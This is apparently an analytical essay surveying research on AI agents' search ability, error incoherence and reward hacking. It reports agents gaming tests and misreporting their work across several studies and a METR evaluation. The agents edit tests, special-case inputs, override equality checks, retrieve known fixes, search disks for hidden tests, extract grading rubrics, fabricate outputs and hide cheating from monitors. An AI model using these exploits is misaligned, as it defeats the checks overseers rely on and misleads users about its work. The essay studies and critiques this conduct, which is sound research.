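Most of the models in these experiments are now well behind the frontier. Frontier scores have risen sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that tests exploration of unfamiliar environments. When it launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, while humans could solve every environment. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software around the model and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models.

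*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 rounds to learn about an unknown market, a set of suppliers or the preferences of workers. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, later ones generally scored higher.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a current model can search well on hard problems. It compares models with 24 experts with relevant research experience on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always implemented them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end processor. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt in less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months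 since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled roughly every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for reward hacking by having an AI auditor review every run and confirming its findings by hand. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or two other frontier models, so a strong search need not end in an exploit. However, the setup left little room for exploits, because the model under test could not see the test data or the other agent's code, could not run experiments itself, and had its requests read by a monitor. The researchers also checked by hand only what the auditor had flagged, so they would not have caught exploits it missed.

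The toy tasks have another limitation that I think matters more than the age of the models.

The models that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested had to answer with one query at a time and could not run code. A coding agent could write the few-line routine that outperformed them.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proposing each candidate directly with the same model when it could write and run programs between evaluations. In both conditions, the model had a limited number of evaluations on problems in five areas, including chip design and database tuning. Writing and running programs raised the model's scores by 30.3% on average, enough to beat the best conventional optimizers in four of the five areas. On one chip-layout problem, the agent fitted a simple formula to the layouts it had already tried and used it to construct a better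 one. Its best score rose from 0.551 after one new evaluation to 0.664 after four.

In a separate comparison, handing the search to a conventional optimizer partway through worked about as well as letting the agent finish it. The optimizer scored 0.475 on its own and 0.570 when it took over from the agent, while the agent scored 0.569 when it did the whole search. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 0.591 on a five-task challenge, and Chen and colleagues consider the benchmark far from saturated.

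### An outer loop that exploits loose verifiers

If a model explores poorly, a program around it can keep the search going. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good example. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that maximises or minimises some measure.

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model writes modified versions of some of the better ones, an automatic verifier scores the results, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. In the mode the researchers used most, each program is itself a search routine with a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds, and it is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

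The language model in this loop does not have to be especially good. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the best published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model fell short on harder problems. Adding a weaker model to a strong one sometimes improved the results, possibly because it contributed more varied ideas.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was a verifier that checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at a finite set of points. As a hypothetical example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though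 it equals −1 halfway between neighbouring points.

Someone who picked ordinary smooth functions would almost never run into this flaw, because a function that is positive at 101 closely spaced points is usually positive between them too. In this search, however, negative values raise the score. Programs whose functions dip below zero between the points, where the verifier does not check, therefore score higher, and the loop keeps them and builds on them.

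A finer grid would not solve the problem, because a faster oscillation could pass that too. Some of the researchers' other verifiers are deliberately strict to avoid this kind of gap. For a problem about points in the plane, the verifier gave the worst possible score whenever two points came too close together or three almost lined up, because rounding errors could then affect the result. In another problem, the goal was to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two bends. The researchers allowed only very small movements at each step, since a shape might otherwise pass through a wall between two checks, and they counted only the parts of the solid that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

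AlphaEvolve's results also depended on what the researchers told it was possible. On one geometry problem, it kept producing constructions well short of the best known size. When the researchers told it that this size was achievable, without explaining how, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that size. A weak result may therefore partly reflect a low target, which one sentence in a prompt can raise.

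### From toy searches to real checkers

Poor exploration in a toy task is weak evidence that an agent will miss flaws in a real checker, because toy tasks remove most of the clues that a real checker provides. A test suite has readable code and descriptive names, and a permission rule may return an error message that explains the refusal. Such clues make a large difference to search. When Chen and colleagues hid the task and variable names in six realistic problems, the agent's average score was 0.465, compared with 0.595 with the names visible.

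A model that recognises a problem can skip almost all of the search. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026), Claude Opus 5 beat a standard statistical optimizer on most of a set of well-known test functions. It often identified the function from a few values and then jumped towards the known optimum. When the researchers disguised the functions, it did worse, especially on those with more dimensions. Many test scripts also follow common patterns, and an agent that recognises a pattern might go straight to its usual weakness.

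An exploit also only has to pass a test, whereas the toy tasks measure how close a model gets to the best solution. In TreeSearch, a model that enters a trap and never leaves gets a poor score, but it would easily pass a test that required a value of 8.

However, the models in these experiments had an explicit instruction to maximise and a visible score. An agent fixing an ordinary bug has neither, and will probably stop at the first fix that passes the tests. So the experiments are better evidence of how well models can search than of how hard they search by default.

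The toy results apply most directly to flaws that come with no clues and no partial credit. Suppose a permission rule wrongly approves a destructive command only when four of its 15 on-off options are set a particular way. An agent that changes one option after each refusal could easily miss the flaw, much as Qwen2.5-7B missed the four-variable clause. But random combinations would hit it about once in 16 tries, and a coding agent can write a script that tries them in a few seconds.

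## Are failures on long tasks random or systematic?

An agent that fails the same task 30 times might repeat one mistake or make a different one each time. Repeating a mistake suggests a consistent cause, such as a false belief or a wrong goal, while varied mistakes suggest confusion. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same tasks to see which pattern becomes more common as tasks get longer and models get more capable.

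### Splitting an error into two parts

The researchers start from a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. They then define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the measure is the variance summed over all the questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model gets the same wrong result every time, and 1 if its results are right on average and all the error is scatter. Statisticians usually apply the bias-variance decomposition to a model retrained several times. Here the model stays fixed, and the runs differ only in the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

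Coding tasks give the simplest example. A unit test either passes, which counts as 1, or fails, which counts as 0, and the target is 1. If an agent passes the test in a fraction p of its runs, then:

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = 1 − p
- incoherence = p

If the agent passes 24 of 30 runs, the error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so incoherence is 0.8. If it passes only 6 of 30, the variance is still 0.16, but bias rises to 0.64 and incoherence falls to 0.2.

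For a single test, incoherence is therefore the pass rate. For a task with several tests, it is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the agent fails it. If an agent fails one test in 3 of 30 runs and a second test in all 30, its incoherence is about 0.08, because most of the error comes from the second test, which it never passes.

Multiple-choice questions also show whether a model's wrong answers vary. Suppose the right answer is A and error is measured as a squared distance. A model that always answers B has an incoherence of 0. A model that picks evenly among B, C and D is also always wrong, but its incoherence is one third. The paper's main multiple-choice results use a version of incoherence based on KL divergence, and the researchers found similar patterns with the other versions they tried.

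### What the researchers ran

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). For agentic tasks, they used 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. They also asked safety questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

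Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science questions, the three frontier models gave a probability for every option, so an unsure model did not have to guess. The researchers also posed the safety questions without answer options. These open-ended versions have no single right answer, so the researchers converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and measured only how much the vectors scattered.

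### Longer runs have less consistent errors

The most robust finding is that, in every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers grouped questions by how much reasoning or how many actions a model used on average, then calculated incoherence for each group. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise as tasks got longer, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly.

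The safety questions followed the same pattern, with a few exceptions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, but this example was chosen because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so these comparisons mix length with difficulty. Imran, a commenter on LessWrong, considers the result trivially obvious. Imran argues that harder tasks produce more mistakes but give models no reason to pursue wrong goals more often, so mistakes must make up a larger share of failures.

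This objection rests on too narrow a definition of bias. In these experiments, bias includes any repeated mistake, such as a false belief about chemistry, not just the pursuit of a wrong goal, and harder questions could easily produce more of those mistakes. On a single pass/fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so greater difficulty even lowers incoherence. On SWE-bench, however, longer tasks had both more test failures and higher incoherence, so a larger share of the failures must have come from tests that the agents sometimes passed.

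The researchers also compared runs on the same question, which holds difficulty constant. They split each question's runs at the median length and found substantially higher incoherence in the longer half, with little difference in accuracy. Another LessWrong reader replied that this comparison does not establish the cause. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The incoherence would then be a property of the question, whichever model answered it. The same reader accepts that length and incoherence are correlated, and the main finding depends only on that correlation.

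Runs may also get long because the agent has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, performance on GPQA improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were enough to make a model inconsistent, incoherence should have risen. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but developers have not published how these budgets work. A run that is unusually long for its task is therefore probably a better warning sign than a large budget.

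Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contributed half of the error, averaging 32 answers would reduce incoherence from 50% to about 3%. Agents can rarely use this method because their actions often make changes they can't undo, such as deleting a database.

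### Larger models are not reliably more consistent

The results on model size are much less clear. On easy MMLU questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group, while variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

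Hägele and colleagues also include a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first reported in a 2023 essay. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot.

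The last evidence on size comes from small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, which the researchers trained to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, moving 0.005 downhill at every step. The researchers recorded 20,000 such searches and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

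As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. A LessWrong critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that it will have the ability and use it for the wrong purpose. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in toy systems often extend to much larger models, and that such measurements are a better guide than thought experiments.

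The design of the experiment also limits what it can show. The small models always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one problem. An optimizer that moves exactly 0.005 at every step will keep stepping over the lowest point instead of settling there, so even a model that imitated it perfectly would probably end up scattered around that point, with errors that were mostly variance.

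The critic also thinks the paper's abstract overemphasizes settings where larger models were more incoherent. By the critic's count, incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most experiments, and Gemma 3's fell in four of five difficulty groups. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings show a clear rise. But those two settings, the survey and the small imitators, are the least informative about real agents. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater capability does not consistently make errors more systematic, fits the evidence better.

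### Why a language model has to learn to optimize

Sohl-Dickstein wrote the 2023 essay in response to a common fear that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue a goal nobody intended. The essay proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans are very intelligent but often undermine their own plans, and in Sohl-Dickstein's experience, language models that misbehaved were almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal.

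Hägele and colleagues support this theory with an argument about dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by some rule, like the weather. A language model is one because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. An optimizer is a dynamical system that keeps making progress towards a goal. This requirement is very demanding because the number of constraints needed to guarantee progress at every step often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a language model's state has many. Small errors also tend to accumulate over a run unless something corrects them.

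The paper adds that the optimizers of any fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system chosen at random would almost certainly not be one. It concludes that nobody should expect a model to act as an optimizer without considerable effort, or expect this to be easier than training in other properties. Its example of the resulting kind of failure is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

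The LessWrong critique answers the measure-zero claim with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models write it fluently because training does not pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and replied that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. Sohl-Dickstein also expects models to act more like optimizers of their training targets as they improve, and thinks the open question is what their remaining failures will look like.

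The argument gives little reason to expect future agents to search weakly. AI companies are already working hard to train agents to search persistently, because an agent has to make steady progress to complete a long task. But if persistent search comes mainly from training, two models of similar general ability could differ greatly in how hard they search, and a new training method could quickly change how hard agents search.

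### A narrow meaning of "incoherent"

In the "Hot Mess" paper, "incoherence" refers only to how errors vary between runs, not to contradicting oneself or losing a train of thought, as in everyday English. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. This model hardly ever fails, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent because its answers never vary.

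Sohl-Dickstein accepted the second example but thought the first model would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary between copies and over time. A co-author admitted that the word had caused much confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers have since revised the paper and the blog post to make clear that they measure only the make-up of a model's errors.

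That author also distinguished consistency between runs from consistency within a single run. The experiments did not measure the second kind, which matters more for worst-case inputs. Suppose an agent fails a task in one run after spending 200 steps looking for a way around a permission rule, but completes the task honestly in the next. Its results vary greatly between runs, so its incoherence is high. But the first run was still a determined search, and the permission rule had to withstand all 200 steps.

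The critic also complains that the paper ignores AI systems that deliberately hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This reply holds only if the tests can detect that outcome. A system that behaved well during testing would show no error to split into bias and variance.

### Different failures behind the same number

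Another objection is that incoherence combines failures with different causes. One LessWrong reader describes three such failures. An agent may read an important warning early on and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for information that is one tool call away. Or it may have all the relevant information and still make the wrong choice.

The reader suggests a way to separate the three kinds of failure. If a failure disappears when the relevant information is repeated just before the decision, it was of the first kind. If a remaining failure disappears when the agent has an explicit way to ask for more information, it was of the second kind. Any failures left are of the third kind. The reader expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long runs, which is plausible, but the paper's data cannot confirm it.

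Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism, and they call complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings an important open problem. They counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, errors were more incoherent on questions where "Wait" made up more of the reasoning, possibly because the models were reviewing their work too cautiously.

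The causes matter because they need different remedies. The first two kinds of failure are forms of confusion, which better memory or a well-timed reminder could prevent. Neither remedy would do much to stop an agent that understands the permission rule and decides to get around it.

### Variation gives selection something to work on

The experiments count only the errors the checker detected, so they can't measure how often agents reach worst-case inputs. If an agent passed a SWE-bench test through an exploit, the formula would count it as a success. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had sound targets, and they chose multiple-choice answers and unit tests partly to keep the measurements well defined.

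Inconsistency makes it easier for an outer loop to find a worst-case input. Running an agent 10,000 times is no better than running it once if the output is always the same. If the outputs vary, the loop has 10,000 different candidates, and a few of them may be in the failure set.

Averaging therefore reduces the effect of variation between answers, whereas selecting the highest-scoring answer can turn that variation into failures. Suppose that one answer in 100 is a bad one that a scoring model rates above all the others. If the outer loop averages 32 answers, bad ones receive about 1% of the weight on average. If it instead keeps the highest-scoring of the 32, it returns a bad answer 27.5% of the time.

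Not all variation helps a search. Runs that differ only in their variable names give an outer loop almost nothing to choose from, and models often explore poorly even when told to maximise. Incoherence is also a poor measure of useful variation. An agent that writes 30 different patches, all of which fail the test, has an incoherence of zero, but those patches may affect the rest of the system in different ways, and one of them might get past a weaker checker. To estimate what an outer loop could find, a company would have to examine the outputs themselves, for example by counting how many different kinds of command the agent sends over repeated runs.

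The paper's own framework also gives a reason to expect more systematic exploitation in future. It divides bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, the first gap and the variance may both approach zero. The second gap remains, because getting better at pursuing a flawed objective doesn't correct the flaw.

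Suppose a flawed training objective causes 0.02 of a total error of 0.2, and variance causes the rest. If variance falls to 0.01, the total error is only 0.03, but the flawed objective now causes two-thirds of it. Hägele and colleagues worry that this part of the error will become the largest wherever developers specify training objectives poorly, so they recommend giving relatively more attention to reward hacking. Their prediction of accidents without a consistent purpose applies only to goals that nobody trained a model to pursue. When training rewards a model for satisfying a flawed checker, they expect its remaining failures to become more consistent as it improves.

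## What have agents done to pass a test they could not pass honestly?

Ordinary benchmarks count an exploit as a success. To expose exploits, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that no program that follows the specification can pass. An agent that passes has therefore violated the specification.

### Tests that contradict the specification

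The researchers started with 349 bugs from real software projects and 103 contest-style programming problems, and made two impossible versions of each. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. If the specification implies that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct check and adds the wrong one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed one.

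On the bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tests and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 each passed about half of the conflicting tests, while the older GPT-4.1 rarely passed any. Exploits were less common on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tests.

The conflicting version is better evidence of exploitation, because no sensible reading of a specification requires a function to return two different answers for the same input. An agent that finds a single odd expected answer may instead assume that the test shows what the user really wants. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 defended the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

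The researchers found four kinds of exploit:

- **Editing the test**, despite the instruction not to.
- **Special-casing**, in which the program recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.
- **Keeping a hidden count** of earlier calls, so that the same input can produce a different answer the second time.
- **Changing how comparison works**, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any text.

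Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the exploits by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks. This takes almost no search, and it isn't always hidden. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one incorrect check and left a comment explaining why the original was wrong. GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds of exploit, and each kind made up more than 14% of their exploits. One of o3's solutions was clearly not a good-faith fix, because it made two objects count as different until the test had compared their order, and as equal from then on.

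### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

One objection to these results is that the agents had no honest way to pass. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents did have honest options, at least on two of the three tasks. The researchers planted a shortcut in each dataset and asked seven agents to build statistical models that scored as well as possible on a public test set. They then measured the same models on fresh data with the shortcut removed.

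In the first task, samples from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up the user's earlier values instead of learning a relationship that would hold for new users. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the test samples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50%.

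Two language models judged the submitted solutions and, on average, classified 57.1% of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the first two tasks but only 16.3% on the coin flips, the one task with nothing to learn. The 16.3% understates the rule-breaking, because agents often used the test labels while experimenting, and the judges counted this only if the final solution depended on it. Still, impossibility can't be the main explanation for exploits when the rates were so high on tasks with an honest solution.

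However, the judges' definition was broad enough to include ordinary optimization that arrived at the shortcut without any deliberate attempt to exploit it. Using a customer's past values is also a standard and often sensible technique if the same customers will appear again, and half the runs had no instruction to build something that worked for new customers. The other half included a rule that warned against exactly these shortcuts, so the 54.0% rate in those runs is harder to excuse.

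Agents also exploit tests outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding, and every model exploited the specification in most of them. In a data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary. A 2025 study by Palisade Research had already found models replacing a chess engine with a dummy program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe that study as a single toy setting, and their own results are better evidence of how widespread the behaviour is.

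### Looking up a published fix

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix may be on the web or in the project's version history, the record of changes to its code. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor used an AI auditor to read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 runs, the agent found the fix online in 57% and in the version history in 9%.

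When Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited runs passed at the same 87.1% rate, about 55% of all runs succeeded with a retrieved fix, but only 14 points of the score depended on the open environment. **Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have fixed about three-quarters of the bugs in those runs without looking up the answer.** Most of the retrieval was a convenience, and looks more like satisficing than a search for a flaw in the checker.

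Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool, trains a model that competes with Claude and promotes its own private benchmark as less vulnerable to this problem. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score drops also don't depend on the auditor's judgement.

A more serious objection is that good programmers look up existing fixes all the time. The US standards agency NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. That definition is right for deciding whether a benchmark score is meaningful, but for judging how hard an agent searches, it counts a lot of ordinary behaviour as cheating.

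The trick was already known, since NIST had listed cases in late 2025 of agents searching a project's history for later fixes and looking up benchmark answers online. Checking two well-known places for an answer involves very little searching.

### What agents try after a route closes

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such look-ups fail. They gave three open models 300 bug-fixing tasks, three times each, after removing later fixes from the local project history. Depending on the model, the agents attempted some kind of shortcut in 61–90% of runs with internet access and 59–91% without it. Removing internet access reduced the share of runs in which a shortcut worked from 44–79% to 24–34%.

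Many of the remaining successes probably came from memory, because Ludwig and colleagues also counted it as a shortcut when a model reconstructed code from fixes it had seen in training. No sandbox can block that, and whether it should count as a shortcut is debatable. On a second benchmark with newly written tasks, two of the three models still attempted shortcuts without internet access, in 57% and 74% of runs, but none of the attempts succeeded.

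In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) followed the attempts in more detail. Gui ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had no network access and could not edit anything. Gui had also removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find.

Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The agents usually tried honestly first. When that stalled, they looked for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted material in the version-control system's internal storage, and then searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui sorted the attempts into 15 kinds, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 11 of them over its three runs on a single task.

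In another task, the same model had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It noted that the task looked like a benchmark and that people often build benchmarks from full copies of a project, so the copy might still contain the fix. It searched the copy's source, leftover data, the network and the installed packages. When it found nothing, it wrote its own fix.

Here models switched readily between routes, unlike in the toy search problems, where they often kept varying one idea. But each route here took only a few commands. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that contained the answers. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits that explanation, although Gui did not have access to their training. A model that already has a list of places to look for answers can search broadly without being good at exploration.

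Gui reports which kinds of attempt occurred over three runs, but not how many runs included one. Some of the searches through installed software may have been ordinary engineering, as Gui acknowledges for a task about a broken build.

Most of the attempts were on harder tasks. No model made one when asked to correct a malformed email address or add a missing file-type label. ImpossibleBench, by contrast, found more exploits on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible because an agent doesn't need an exploit when it can easily fix the bug honestly. Once the test is impossible, a simpler task leaves the agent less code to understand before it can build an exploit.

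Results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that these rates are not fixed traits of a model. Gui also ran that model on all 20 tasks, found almost nothing suspicious, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor caught the same model retrieving fixes in more than half its runs. Cursor used the model's maximum effort setting and left the internet open, whereas Gui's agents could only read files and plan. Jain also notes that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased the number of attempts.

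Developers have seen escalation during their own work too. Rogero describes agents trying other commands when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much greater escalation.

### Very long tasks

Agents have more reason to look for a shortcut on tasks that take a person days or weeks, even when an honest solution exists. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of such tasks, the agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code and match its output exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

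METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, helped develop MirrorCode and reported on an early version of it in the May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Rogero's summary, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts, including those where the hack failed. It tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

These tasks were very hard but not impossible. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a slightly later model than Opus 4.6, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. It passed all but one of 2,001 tests. A human engineer would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.6 may still have been unable to do many of the tasks honestly. Epoch AI describes the released benchmark as cheat-resistant, with no internet access and no copy of the original code, so the early figure may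 not apply to it. Judging by Ludwig and colleagues' results, though, better isolation probably reduces successful exploits more than it reduces attempts.

A month later, cheating made a model nearly impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

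| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks, because METR had detected cheating in every attempt at them. METR gave no overall cheating rate, but said the rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

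METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. OpenAI allowed an unflattering result to appear. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation for GPT-5.6.

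### Did the agents have clear instructions?

Some of these agents may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, but clear instructions did not stop the reward hacking in tests METR ran for its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which dealt mainly with o3. Rogero reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when METR added a request not to cheat. It fell to 70% with either a request not to reward hack or a long appeal explaining that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. It rose to 95% when METR asked the agent to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

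The differences between the prompts may mean little. A rate of 95% could come from as few as 20 runs, and with samples of that size, 70% and 80% would differ by only two runs. More importantly, the rate stayed at 70% or above with every version of the prompt.

Ludwig and colleagues had far more success. Their original prompt neither allowed nor prohibited looking for an existing solution. They then added a rule requiring agents to work only from the project in front of them and prohibiting the use of the original source online, later versions, remembered solutions and local caches. Attempts to look up a solution fell from 59–91% of runs to 9–14%. For two of the three models, the rule lowered scores by almost exactly as much as cutting off the internet had. The original prompt's ambiguity therefore explains much of the look-up behaviour in these models.

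It doesn't explain everything, because the warning in BAITBENCH specifically mentioned the planted shortcuts and still lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The warning reduced GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with it. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

One possible reason is that agents had more to lose by obeying the rule in BAITBENCH. Ludwig and colleagues' agents could still solve nearly three-quarters or more of their tasks honestly, but an agent in BAITBENCH that gave up the shortcut had to accept a worse score on the only measure it could see. The rule in BAITBENCH was also harder to apply, because going online for a fix is a distinct action, while relying on repeated customers is one aspect of an otherwise normal statistical model. Neither team tested these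 explanations.

ImpossibleBench provides some support for the first one. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with strict instructions to stop and explain any flaw. On the more complex bug-fixing tasks, a similarly strict prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. But when Zhong and colleagues gave agents an acceptable way to finish without passing, by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on those tasks dropped to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

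### What the agents knew and admitted

An agent can use a shortcut without realising that anyone would object. Prasad and colleagues had another model look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had called reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness in 88% to 100% of these runs, but naming the shortcut was enough to count. The agents questioned whether the shortcut was valid much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so explicitly in 34.7% of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs.

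In a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero cites, models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning for 72% of exploits, and they often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But CyberScoop reports that models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. All five attempted to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

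Another model reading the transcript will also miss many exploits. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the bug-fixing tasks. Some of the missed exploits came with a plausible justification, like the one about backward compatibility.
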